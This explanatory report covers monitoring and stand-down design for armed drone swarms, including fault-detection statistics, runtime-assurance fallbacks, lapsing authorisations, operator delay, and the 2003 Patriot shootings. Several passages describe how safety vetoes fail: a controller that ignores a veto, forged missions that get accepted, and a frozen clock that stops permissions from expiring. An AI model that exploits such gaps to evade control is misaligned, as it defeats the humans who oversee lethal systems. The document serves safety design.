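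Monitors that detect different faults should not decide a stand-down by majority vote. If only one of three can detect a position error, the other two will always outvote it. Voting can also add delay, because the swarm has to wait for a second monitor to raise an alarm. An alarm from any one monitor should be enough to trigger a stand-down, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false-alarm rate down.

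### Adding up evidence over time

A monitor that judges each reading separately throws away information, because several slightly odd readings in a row can mean more than one very odd reading. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, review methods that add up the evidence instead. The best known is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which came from factory quality control. It keeps a running score, W:

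Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log[f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ)])

Here xₙ is the latest reading, f₁(xₙ) is how likely an unfit member is to produce that reading, and f₀(xₙ) is how likely a fit one is to produce it. The logarithm is natural. Readings that suggest a fault raise the score and normal readings lower it, but never below zero, so a long healthy period can't hide a new fault. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, *b*.

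For example, the reading x could be a member's eastward position error, as measured by its neighbours. Suppose the readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 unit, averaging 0 for a fit member and 1 for an unfit one. The logarithm then simplifies to x − 0.5. In this invented run, the fault starts at check 5 and the threshold is 4.

| Check | Reading | Added to score | Score | Probability of a fault |
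|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.8% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.8% |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 4.3 (alarm) | 20% |

The alarm comes on the fifth reading after the fault begins. A monitor that triggered only when a single reading exceeded 3, which happens about 0.1% of the time with a healthy member, would have raised no alarm.

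The last column uses a related method, Shiryaev's test, which also needs an estimate of how often faults start (here, a 0.1% chance at each check). It gives the probability that a fault has started, which can be compared directly with the thresholds from the cost rule. This probability passes the valley swarm's 2% threshold at check 7, two checks before the CUSUM alarm. Reaching the interceptors' 75% threshold would take about three more readings like these after check 9. Shiryaev proved that a probability threshold is the best rule when each false alarm carries a fixed penalty and each moment of delay adds a constant one. The best threshold is not exactly H/(H + C), because the monitor can also wait for another reading.

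A threshold on the probability also limits the share of false alarms. If a monitor raises an alarm only at 90% or above, at most 10% of its alarms will be false, provided its probabilities are right. With a 2% threshold, up to 98% could be false, so anyone who sets a threshold that low has to accept that most stand-downs will be unnecessary.

### Delay, distance and weapons released

Raising the CUSUM threshold *b* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. A healthy member goes at least eᵇ checks, on average, before a false alarm. The average detection delay, in checks, is roughly *b* divided by the average amount a faulty reading adds to the score, which is 0.5 in the example. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about five checks to the delay.

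The next table assumes that the monitor checks each of 50 members once a second and that the aircraft fly at 20 metres per second. The false-alarm figures are approximate upper limits, so designers can usually use simulation to find a slightly lower threshold.

| Threshold (b) | Average time to a false alarm, per member | Chance of a false alarm among 50 members in 20 minutes | Delay in detecting a fault | Distance flown |
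|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 | 17 minutes | almost 100% | 14 seconds | 280 metres |
| 9.2 | 2.8 hours | almost 100% | 18 seconds | 370 metres |
| 11.5 | 28 hours | 45% | 23 seconds | 460 metres |
| 13.8 | 12 days | 6% | 28 seconds | 550 metres |

Detection is only part of the delay. FAA's *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), guidance for rocket operators, also lists hardware, software, communication and the safety officer's decision as sources of delay. If the operator takes 15 seconds to decide and the order takes two to arrive, the delay grows from 28 seconds to 45, during which the aircraft fly 900 metres. A swarm that releases a weapon every ten seconds would release four in that time.

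At one check a minute, as in the false-alarm example, the same test would take about 28 minutes, which is longer than the mission. Checking more often helps only if each reading adds new information, and ten readings of the same gust in one second add little more information than one reading.

The size of the fault matters even more. If the fault shifts the readings by half as much, detection takes about four times as long. The formula also assumes that the designers know what the fault looks like. In *Multi-rank Subspace Change-point Detection with Application in Monitoring Robotic Swarms*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested a version of CUSUM that learns the pattern of the change as data arrives. In one simulation with a weak signal, it needed 196 observations to detect the change, compared with 53 for a test given the pattern in advance and 1,226 for a simpler method that used only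 the latest window of data. With a strong signal, though, the simpler method was faster than theirs.

Watching for several patterns at once can add little delay. Lee and colleagues ran ten tests in parallel and raised the alarm when any one of them did. They made each test ten times stricter to keep the overall false-alarm rate down. The average delay was 107 observations, compared with 102 for a single test designed for the kind of change that occurred.

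They also applied the method to logs from four outdoor flights by 30 drones. In three flights, its score grew fastest within 37 seconds of the largest physical change in the group's movement. In the fourth, which had obstacles, the gap was 409 seconds, perhaps because the disturbance came in several stages. The team compared these times after the flights, and the changes were in formation and movement rather than known faults. The test therefore gives little evidence of how quickly a monitor would detect a dangerous swarm.

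CUSUM is not always the best choice either. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* reports that in the propeller tests, at an 80% detection rate, CUSUM had a false-alarm rate of 55.1%, nearly three times that of the paper's own method.

### Graded responses

A stand-down need not be the first response to a doubtful reading. Airliner systems have two levels, a traffic alert that tells the pilots to look and a stronger advisory that tells them how to manoeuvre. A swarm could have four:

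- warn the operator
- restrict the swarm, for example by requiring a second sensor to confirm each target
- withhold fire while the search continues
- withdraw the affected members

Each level can have its own threshold under the cost rule. The comparison is between the extra cost of moving up one level and the extra harm this prevents if the swarm is unfit. For the valley search, invented values might be:

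| Level | Extra cost if the swarm is fit | Extra harm prevented if it is unfit | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Restrict | 0.4 | 40 | 1% |
| Withhold fire | 1.5 | 38 | 3.8% |
| Withdraw | 10 | 10 | 50% |

The first three levels together cause a loss of 2 and prevent a loss of 98, the same totals as before, but the threshold for withholding fire has risen from 2% to 3.8%. The milder steps have already removed much of the danger, so withholding fire requires stronger evidence. In the nine-check run, the operator would get a warning at check 5, and the swarm would withhold fire from check 7 but would not withdraw.

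Withholding fire is especially useful when the monitor has detected a problem but can't tell which member is at fault, because a swarm that holds its fire can wait for better evidence more safely than one that keeps attacking. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X, the newer collision avoidance system, may also wait when two aircraft are at nearly the same height, until it is clear which will pass above the other.

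### Thresholds for each phase of the mission

The threshold should change during a mission because the harm a fault could do changes. On a flight over empty ground with the weapons locked, a fault can do little harm, so a fairly high threshold makes sense. Before a strike, the potential harm rises sharply and the threshold should fall. In the last few seconds before a munition hits, there may be no time to detect a new fault, so the important check has to come earlier.

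The launch rules in the eCFR require limits that stop a faulty rocket before it enters a period of much greater danger to the public. A swarm could have a similar check before it enters a populated area or arms its weapons, and proceed only if its data is fresh and the probability of a fault is low. The rules also let operators end the abort requirement late in a flight if they have validated the rocket's critical parameters and an abort would no longer reduce the risk much.

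Missing data need a separate threshold. If a member stops reporting, a basic CUSUM score stays where it is, so a silent member would never trigger an alarm. FAA guidance covers how long a rocket may fly without tracking data and treats flight over populated areas separately. A swarm could have a longer limit on missing data in transit and a much shorter one before a strike.

### When the swarm may resume

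If the same threshold stops and restarts the weapons, a probability that hovers around it will switch them on and off. Suppose the limit for withholding fire is 3.8% and successive readings are 3.5%, 4.1%, 3.6%, 4.0% and 3.4%. The swarm would stop and restart twice in five checks. The usual remedy is to set a lower limit for resuming fire, for example by requiring the probability to stay below 1% for 30 seconds. ACAS X instead limits switching by penalizing changes that strengthen or reverse its advice.

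A lower limit alone is not enough to decide when to end a stand-down, because the evidence may improve while the fault remains. An intermittent fault can disappear for 30 seconds and return during the next strike. A munition that has stopped attacking produces no new evidence about its attack functions. A CUSUM score that restarts from zero after an alarm doesn't show that the member has recovered.

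If the recognition software has mistaken tractors for trucks, waiting will not help, since the software will make the same mistake when the next tractor appears in the same light. Permission to resume should therefore depend on positive evidence, such as a known cause that has gone away, an independent check of the function that failed, and renewed approval from the operator. A swarm member that triggers the alarm again after resuming should stay out for the rest of the mission.

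## How is a weapon disengaged, and what if the link is cut?

The operator may be out of contact or too slow to respond when a threshold is crossed, so designers give part of the job to software on board each member of the swarm. They usually use runtime assurance, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over when a monitor finds the complex controller near a safety limit.

### How runtime assurance works

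The arrangement has four parts. A complex controller handles tasks such as planning a search, and may be too complicated to verify. A monitor checks the vehicle's state and the controller's next command against set limits. If the command would break a limit, a switch blocks it and hands control to the fallback, a much simpler controller that engineers have verified. Once the danger has passed, the switch can hand control back.

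The complex controller can be a human pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. At about the third call, an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That system has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

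The US Air Force's Air Combat Command wants the system to act only when necessary to prevent a crash. But the fallback has to start early enough to work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can no longer brake in time. The monitor therefore has to watch for the last point from which the fallback can still succeed, which comes well before the limit. The fallback must also end in a state the vehicle can maintain. A quadcopter can stop and hover, while a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle.

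The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. The founding papers listed in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) were about upgrading control software while the system keeps running. Engineers could try a new controller because the old, trusted one would take over if the new one misbehaved. The term "runtime assurance" dates from 1999, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi.

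Most work on runtime assurance concerns flight, where a monitor can measure height and distance. A weapon's fallback is not to fire, which is even simpler than an aircraft's fallback of pulling up. The monitor is harder to build, because no simple, trusted program can tell a tractor from a truck. Runtime assurance can enforce limits on area, position error or the age of data, but it cannot ensure that the weapon recognizes targets correctly.

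Even for flight, the monitor has to be very good. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, calculated how good for a search-and-rescue swarm that exists only on paper. They wanted fewer than one uncontrolled crash in ten million flight hours. They assumed that a flight computer fails once in 10,000 hours and that the monitor's own hardware fails undetected once in 100 million. If C is the share of dangerous faults that the monitor catches, then:

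10⁻⁴ × (1 − C) + 10⁻⁸ < 10⁻⁷

This gives a C of more than 99.91%. The best method in the propeller tests described earlier fell far short of that, though damaged blades are a different kind of fault.

### Keeping the switch out of reach

A veto is useless if the software it restrains can ignore it. In *Guarded Swarms in the Loop*, Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues (2026) showed this by simulating two aircraft and a ground vehicle with real autopilot code. They made one aircraft's controller steer towards a building. A separate safety board detected the danger and issued a veto.

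In the first version, the controller itself was supposed to act on the veto but did not, and the aircraft hit the building at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs. In the second version, a separate gate between the controller and the autopilot enforced the same veto, and the aircraft stopped about 6 metres short of the building in all ten runs. The equivalent on a munition would be a lock on the weapon-release circuit that the targeting software cannot open by itself.

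The simulation tested only the logic of this separation, because the board, the gate and the controller all ran on one computer. Testing whether the gate would survive an attack on the whole computer requires separate hardware.

### When one member's fallback endangers another

A manoeuvre that is safe for one aircraft may endanger its neighbours. If one member of a tight formation brakes, the one behind may fly into it. The US Air Force faced a simpler form of this problem with single jets, because dodging another aircraft could mean diving at the ground. Air Force Reserve Command describes a combined system that addresses this by making the fallback for air collisions also take the ground into account.

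Collision avoidance designed for two aircraft can fail when a third is added. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) simulated three aircraft using such a system, and two of them came within 175 feet of each other. When runtime assurance checked all three together, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, just above the 1,500-foot minimum.

That leaves the question of how to protect a larger group without a central controller. Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues (2020), in *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems*, gave every member its own monitor and fallback. Their rule is that any two neighbours must always be able to brake before they get too close:

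d − v²/(4a) ≥ d_min

Here d is the distance between the two members, v is the speed at which they are closing, a is the maximum braking of each, and d_min is the smallest distance allowed. In the simulation's units, the top speed was 2.5, the maximum braking was 5 and the smallest distance allowed was 2. Two members flying straight at each other at top speed close at a speed of 5, so they need 25/20 = 1.25 units to brake. The fallback must take over while they are still more than 3.25 units apart, plus a small margin for the 0.1 seconds until the next check.

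In a simulation, fifteen swarm members flew for 50 seconds, once with ordinary flocking rules and once with the fallbacks added. Under the ordinary rules, members repeatedly came too close to each other until the flock settled at about 40 seconds. Adding the fallbacks prevented this, and the flock settled at about 18 seconds. The fallbacks were in control only 2.47% of the time, so they hardly disturbed the mission.

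Mehmood and colleagues also proved that the rule keeps the whole group safe, but only if every member follows it and senses its neighbours accurately. If one of the two members above doesn't brake, because it is broken or compromised, the other needs 25/10 = 2.5 units and must react at a distance of 4.5 units. The members in this simulation could sense one another only within 4 units, so one uncooperative member would be enough to break the guarantee.

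*Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) tested a different approach, in which a single calculation for the whole group corrected the commands of five small real drones so that their communication network never split. Each calculation took only one or two milliseconds, but the system sent the corrected commands to the drones by radio, so this kind of protection stops working when the link fails.

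Monitors on individual swarm members cannot detect some dangers. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) makes this point about surveillance swarms, in which a violation may arise from what several aircraft do together. In an armed swarm, for example, two munitions might each have valid permission to attack the same truck. Both would pass their own checks, but the second would hit anyone who had come to help after the first strike.

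### Eight ways to disengage a member

The table lists the possible actions roughly from least to most drastic.

| Action | What must still work | Hazard that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Block weapon release | The lock and the signal that triggers it | The member is still flying with a live warhead |
| Exclude it from shared decisions | Links between the other members | It can still attack on its own |
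| Reassign its task | A healthy member with the right equipment | Both members may carry out the task |
| Hold position | Flight control, navigation and power | It may drift, collide or run out of power |
| Return | The same, plus a clear route | It brings a live warhead back to its own side |
| Land | Flight control and open ground below | Civilians or the enemy may find the weapon |
| Disarm | The disarming mechanism and a way to confirm it | The explosive is still there |
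| Self-destruct | The fuse, its trigger and its power supply | Blast and fragments, or a dud |

Blocking weapon release should come first in almost every case because it needs the fewest working parts, particularly if the weapon is locked by default and needs power to unlock. The lock should stay on during all the other actions. Excluding a member from shared decisions protects the others from its false reports, but it is often wrongly treated as a way of stopping the member, which may go on attacking with the information it already has.

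Giacomossi and colleagues propose reassigning tasks by auction, with each task going to the member that bids lowest. A degraded member's bid is infinite for any task that needs agility but carries only a small penalty for relaying radio messages, so the member drops out of the search and becomes a relay. This makes sense for an aircraft with a worn motor, but it would be a bad choice for a compromised member, because that member would then relay the others' orders.

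Holding, returning and landing all depend on controlled flight. In an early simulation by Borghoff and colleagues, two aircraft collided, and the safety system then commanded a capsized quadcopter to hold its position, which did not turn it upright. Drones can also collide when many return at once, so Giacomossi and colleagues assign each one a fixed height based on its identity number. *SwarmNxt* (2026), a research platform for drone swarms, lands a drone automatically if it leaves the safe zone or its position estimate becomes too uncertain. This works in a laboratory with a clear floor, but in Melbourne the same kind of response put hundreds of show drones in the harbour.

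A weapon that self-destructs doesn't have to be collected afterwards, but self-destruct mechanisms have often performed worse in use than in tests. A well-documented example is the M85, an Israeli cluster bomblet with a back-up self-destruct fuse. Tests had suggested that about 1% would fail to explode. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85: An Analysis of Reliability*, studied strike sites from the 2006 war in Lebanon and put the figure at about 10%.

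If three munitions each had a 10% chance of failing to self-destruct, the chance of at least one dud would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If each had a 1% chance, it would be about 3%. Neither figure is a forecast for a swarm, because a drone's electronics are very different from a bomblet's fuse. But the tenfold gap between failure rates in tests and on the battlefield is a good reason not to rely on self-destruction as the only safeguard.

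Self-deactivation is less dramatic. The fuse depends on a battery, and when the battery runs down, the fuse can no longer fire. This needs no order and no working trigger, but it takes time and leaves the explosive where it fell. (Treaties on mines and cluster munitions deal with both kinds of device.)

### Orders that must arrive and permissions that lapse

An operator can stop a distant weapon in two ways. The first is an abort command, which works only if the message arrives and the weapon obeys. The F-16 instructor's orders reached the cockpit, but the pilot was unconscious and could not follow them. The second is time-limited authorisation, which lets the weapon use force only while it has a current permission. The operator's station must keep renewing that permission, so it lapses if messages stop for any reason.

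In the valley search, members 8, 9 and 10 are munitions, and the operator has approved attacks by 8 and 9 on two trucks. Members 8 and 9 fly behind a ridge with member 7, which has only a camera, and all three lose contact. Twenty seconds later, the operator realises that the trucks are tractors. With time-limited authorisation, each permission lasts 15 seconds, and the station renews it every four seconds.

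| Time since contact was lost | Abort command only | Time-limited authorisation as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Members 8 and 9 can attack | Members 8 and 9 can attack |
| 15 seconds | They can still attack | Their permissions have lapsed, and both have locked |
| 20 seconds | The operator orders a stop, which reaches only the seven members still in contact | The same order locks Member 10 at once |
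| 60 seconds, when contact returns | The order arrives, if they have not already struck | They stay locked until the operator renews permission |

The lapse protected the farmers before the operator noticed the mistake. It would not have protected them if either munition had lost contact less than 15 seconds from its target, which is 300 metres at 20 metres per second. The abort command is faster for members still in contact, so a swarm needs both mechanisms.

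A lapse also lets the operator reassign targets safely when members go silent. After 15 seconds, the operator can assume that Members 8 and 9 are locked and give one of their genuine targets to Member 10. With an abort command alone, the silent members might have stopped or crashed, or might be about to attack, so sending Member 10 could lead to two strikes on the same place.

A longer permission causes fewer unnecessary lapses but lets a munition travel farther after losing contact. In this example, the permission lapses when three renewals in a row fail to arrive. If each message independently has a 20% chance of getting lost, a 20-minute mission with 300 renewals would have an average of 300 × 0.8 × 0.2³, or about two, unnecessary lapses per member. Doubling the permission to 30 seconds means that seven renewals in a row would have to fail, which cuts the average to 0.003 but doubles the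 distance a munition can cover after losing contact to 600 metres. Real losses come in bursts, such as when a member is behind a ridge, so a longer permission prevents fewer lapses than this calculation suggests.

Borghoff and colleagues simulated aircraft defending a coast against an intruding drone, using permissions that expired after 15 seconds. The target information also expired, about 18.5 seconds after the system first confirmed the threat. The mission went ahead in every run when the simulated supervisor took up to 10 seconds to approve it, but in none when approval took 20 seconds, because the target information had expired by then. This is a sensible precaution, since an approval should not apply to outdated information, but it also limits how long the supervisor has to think.

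In an early version, the software treated each renewal as a new mission and gave it to the nearest aircraft. As the intruder moved, the nearest aircraft changed, so both aircraft ended up chasing it and collided. A renewal should only extend an existing order, and it should come from the operator's station. If cut-off members could renew one another's permissions, a group behind a ridge could keep itself armed indefinitely.

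Time limits also need a reliable clock. Borghoff and colleagues' safety board ignored sensor readings that were too old. When they froze its clock at a plausible time, the board kept using the last readings from sensors that had stopped reporting, because those readings never counted as too old. A permission timed by the same clock would never expire. They recommend a separate timer on the safety board that no other software can change.

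### What should a member do without a link?

Aircraft often lose contact for harmless reasons, so designers have to decide in advance how they should respond. Giacomossi and colleagues have a member return to base if it loses contact with the rest of the swarm. If the whole swarm loses contact with the ground station, the members make a new plan among themselves and carry on. This is a good rule when the swarm is searching for a lost hiker. An armed swarm could also carry on searching, but its weapons should lock when their permissions lapse.

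Returning is not always right either, because the route home may cross a town, or the aircraft may have lost its navigation as well as its link. An aircraft that can still navigate may return, and one that can only control its flight may land. If it can do neither, its weapon must already be locked.

When contact returns, the members have a backlog of messages to send. In June 2026, the Swedish software company Scaleout described a test in which it cut the link to one of two ground computers. The computer kept analysing images and storing the results. When the link returned, it first sent a signal that it was working, then critical alerts, then routine data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*. On a munition, the first message should probably include whether its weapon is locked.

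Limits set before launch keep working during a link outage because the weapon enforces them itself. The commander can restrict the weapon to an area, a period of time or both. The area limit requires the weapon to know its position accurately, and the Sydney drone show suggested that interference may prevent this just when the limit is needed. The time limit requires an accurate onboard clock. It makes sense to use both limits because a single fault is less likely to defeat both.

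A weapon must also distinguish real orders from forged ones. Authentication should establish that an authorised person sent the order, that nobody has altered it, and that it is new, since an old renewal could otherwise extend a lapsed permission. Borghoff and colleagues' simulation did not authenticate its internal messages, and the planning software accepted a forged mission in every run. The safety board stopped the aircraft before it reached a building, but only because it detected the building. It could not check whether the mission was genuine.

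If stop orders require strict authentication, a damaged radio or a lost key could prevent a real one from working, but without any authentication an enemy could switch off the swarm at will. A forged stop order usually does less harm than a forged attack order, so it is reasonable to authenticate stop orders less strictly. This is harder to justify when the swarm is a ship's only protection.

### Can the operator react in time?

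Even with a perfect link, the operator may be too slow. The 17 seconds allowed earlier for deciding and sending the order might break down as follows, with three more for the munition to respond (all the figures are invented):

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Notice the alert | 2 seconds |
| Understand it | 8 seconds |
| Decide | 5 seconds |
| Send the order | 2 seconds |
| Munition turns away | 3 seconds |
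| Total | 20 seconds |

At 20 metres per second, the munition covers 400 metres in that time. If it is less than 400 metres from the target when an alert comes, the operator can't prevent the strike.

The detection delay makes this worse. Suppose the munition starts its attack 800 metres away and develops a fault at that moment. If the monitor takes 28 seconds to detect the fault, as it did with the strictest threshold in the previous section, the munition is then 240 metres from the target. It will arrive in 12 seconds, but the operator needs 20. An automatic stop would need only the three seconds the munition takes to turn away. This is a strong argument for letting software stop an attack without asking the operator, even where only a person may approve one.

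Some weapons pass the point of no return earlier, before they have done any damage. An unguided bomb can't be recalled once an aircraft has dropped it. A munition in a steep dive may have too little height left to pull out, though it might still be able to lock its warhead. Even with the warhead locked, a 10-kilogram munition travelling at 40 metres per second hits with 8,000 joules, enough to kill someone.

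More vehicles per operator means less time for each. A common estimate of how many vehicles one person can handle is:

number of vehicles = (time each can be left alone ÷ time each needs) + 1

If a munition needs 15 seconds of attention and can then be left for a minute, one operator can handle five, as long as they need attention at different times. If a common-cause failure makes all three munitions in the valley raise an alarm at once, and the operator deals with them one by one, the operator doesn't reach the third for 30 seconds.

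Some of the most relevant evidence comes from *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected simulated missiles in flight, with 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. The missiles flew themselves, and the operators only changed their targets. With 16 missiles, the operators performed significantly worse and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance also tended to fall once operators were busy more than about 70% of the time.

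Manufacturers and armies give much higher numbers. Saab and Sweden's defence ministry have developed a system that reportedly lets one soldier operate up to 100 drones, according to Brussels Signal's *Sweden to test drone swarm as country bolsters NATO defence* (2025). Demonstrations with live weapons have been far smaller. In January 2026, one operator in Florida used Auterion's software to send three armed drones against three targets at once, as Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports from the company's press release. The operator chose the objectives and authorised the attack, and the software flew the drones, according to Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program*.

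One system used in Ukraine usually controls three to eight drones, though its users have tested it with 25. The Decoder reports that it has cut the crew for a strike from nine people to three: a planner, a navigator and a pilot.

These figures mostly show how many drones a person can send out. Noticing that a drone has gone wrong is a different skill, which a demonstration where everything works doesn't test. Hermanns and Teubner, cited by Borghoff and colleagues, found that people under time pressure were worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly in complex tasks.

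A single command that stops every weapon helps, because the operator doesn't have to work out which member is at fault. It should apply to the whole swarm by default, so that it can't fail the way the Melbourne pilot's first command did.

### What the ALMA test needed a link for

In a January 2026 test, a Swedish drone chose its own target and attacked it while a human pilot stood by. The test was part of ALMA, a programme to develop a cheap loitering munition, a weapon that can search an area before it strikes. The arms company BAE Systems Bofors supplied the aircraft, and Scaleout supplied the AI. According to Tom's Hardware, someone pressed a button to start the system. The drone searched for about 200 seconds, located several possible targets and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest. It then flew there and dropped an explosive. The mission took less than 320 seconds.

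The drone needed no link to search, choose or attack, because it did all its computing on board. Scaleout's *Sovereign Edge AI Infrastructure* presents this independence from continuous radio links as the main attraction, since an enemy can't stop the attack by jamming. But people had set the mission's parameters in advance, and Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, points out that the drone relied on a human-drawn map.

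The pilot needed a link to intervene. According to Amir, the connection was continuous, so the pilot could have stepped in. Had it failed, nobody might have been able to stop the attack, because a drone that can keep operating when its link is jammed can also keep operating when an abort command can't reach it. About two minutes passed between the end of the search and the end of the mission. That is enough time to react to a clear warning about one drone, but reacting to warnings about ten would be much harder.

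A 15-second permission would not suit this kind of weapon, because the first long outage would end the mission. Its permission would have to last the full 320 seconds. At roughly 20 metres per second, the airspeed Scaleout gives for a drone in another Arctic demonstration, the weapon could fly 6.4 kilometres in that time. The area limit is therefore the main limit on the harm a mistake could do, but it can't adjust to new events. If a bus stops beside the chosen vehicle after the link is cut, only the drone's own software can call off the attack.

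The drone in that other demonstration, described in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), also kept going when it lost sight of its target. It flew to the target's last known position and resumed the pursuit when it detected the target again. It stored the time of the last sighting and its confidence in that sighting, which could help it decide whether to continue. When confirmations stopped, Borghoff and colleagues' interceptor instead waited at the last known position until its mission expired, and then went home. Scaleout's design is better at hitting a target that hides behind trees, but Borghoff and colleagues' design is safer when the next vehicle to come out may be a different one.

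## When is halting more dangerous than carrying on?

Locking a weapon keeps it from hitting the wrong target but also from protecting anyone. Halting is usually more dangerous than carrying on when an attack is already under way, people depend on the swarm to stop it, and few other people are within reach of its weapons. Halting can also be dangerous if it brings armed aircraft down where people live.

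### The case for stopping early

One reason to stop early is that a faulty weapon is hard to predict. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Army air defences, including the Patriot missile system, for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) calls Patriot's automatic firing software "brittle", meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. A degraded swarm is often in such a situation, so its operator can't assume that it will perform only slightly worse than before.

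Hawley also counts Patriot's mistakes as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that a system's complexity makes inevitable. If that is right, better design will never remove them all, and every such weapon needs a quick way to stop. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, thinks the term makes the mistakes sound less preventable than they were, because people had found many of the faults years earlier but the way the US military buys software left them unfixed. The dispute matters for stand-downs because designers can write a specific stop condition for a known fault but need a more general trigger for an unforeseen one.

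Software also repeats its errors. If ten munitions with the same recognition fault attack at 30-second intervals, a stop order that takes effect 45 seconds after the first strike prevents eight of the ten strikes.

The other worry is escalation, since a mistaken attack may provoke a reply. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Nobody was hurt. If two hostile swarms reacted to each other automatically, they could exchange fire several times before either commander understood the first exchange, though this is a forecast and has not been observed in combat.

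### The case for carrying on

Patriot's record in the same war is also the best evidence that halting can be more dangerous than carrying on. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the interceptions succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. If every battery had stood down after the first mistake, a few days into the war, the troops would have had no protection from the missiles that came later.

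Hawley supports a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which too many missiles arrive for people to deal with one by one. He warns that operators who trust the system too little may restrict it too much. His support carries some weight because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode a decade before the war.

Stopping an attack can also mean losing the mission. The swarm can often look for the target again the next day, whereas a mistaken strike can't be undone. But this argument for halting fails if the target is a rocket launcher that will fire in the meantime.

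Bringing the swarm down can also be dangerous, because munitions that self-destruct can leave duds and aircraft that land leave every warhead on the ground. These are good objections, but they do not apply to locking the weapons while the aircraft keep flying.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

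That is reasonable, since any weapon that can fire carries some risk. But the directive does not define "acceptable", and because the clause also refers to the mission's objectives, a commander could argue that an important mission justifies more risk. The directive's rule for weapons that can't stay within their limits still applies, so the clause is better understood as a standard for designing and fielding weapons than as permission to continue a particular attack.

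### The Patriot shootings of 2003

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery mistook it for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The official British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could match them.
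- The Tornado's identification transponder did not answer, probably because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.
- The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system.

The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing both airmen. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

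Friendly aircraft also far outnumbered missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights against nine missile engagements. If the system had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have reported about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones. The true number may have been far higher. Riggs (2004), a television journalist who had been embedded with a Patriot unit, reports hundreds of false missile tracks in *Blue On Blue*. With 200 false tracks and nine real missiles, only about 4% of the missile symbols on the screens would have been real. Even a 4% chance of a chemical warhead is alarming, so the crews needed better evidence as well as more caution.

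### Off, then on again

Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, batteries switched their launchers to standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, tracking and classifying targets, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Commanders apparently wanted another check before each shot.

On 2 April, a battery near Karbala mistakenly reported an incoming missile, and its command centre marked the track as one. Seconds later, a battery closer to the front also reported a missile and concluded that it was under attack. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which describes a US Central Command summary, reports that each confirmation made the operators more confident. Ding explains that Patriot radars close to one another could create false missile tracks when they followed the same aircraft. The agreement between the batteries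 was therefore weak evidence, because the same interference may have misled both.

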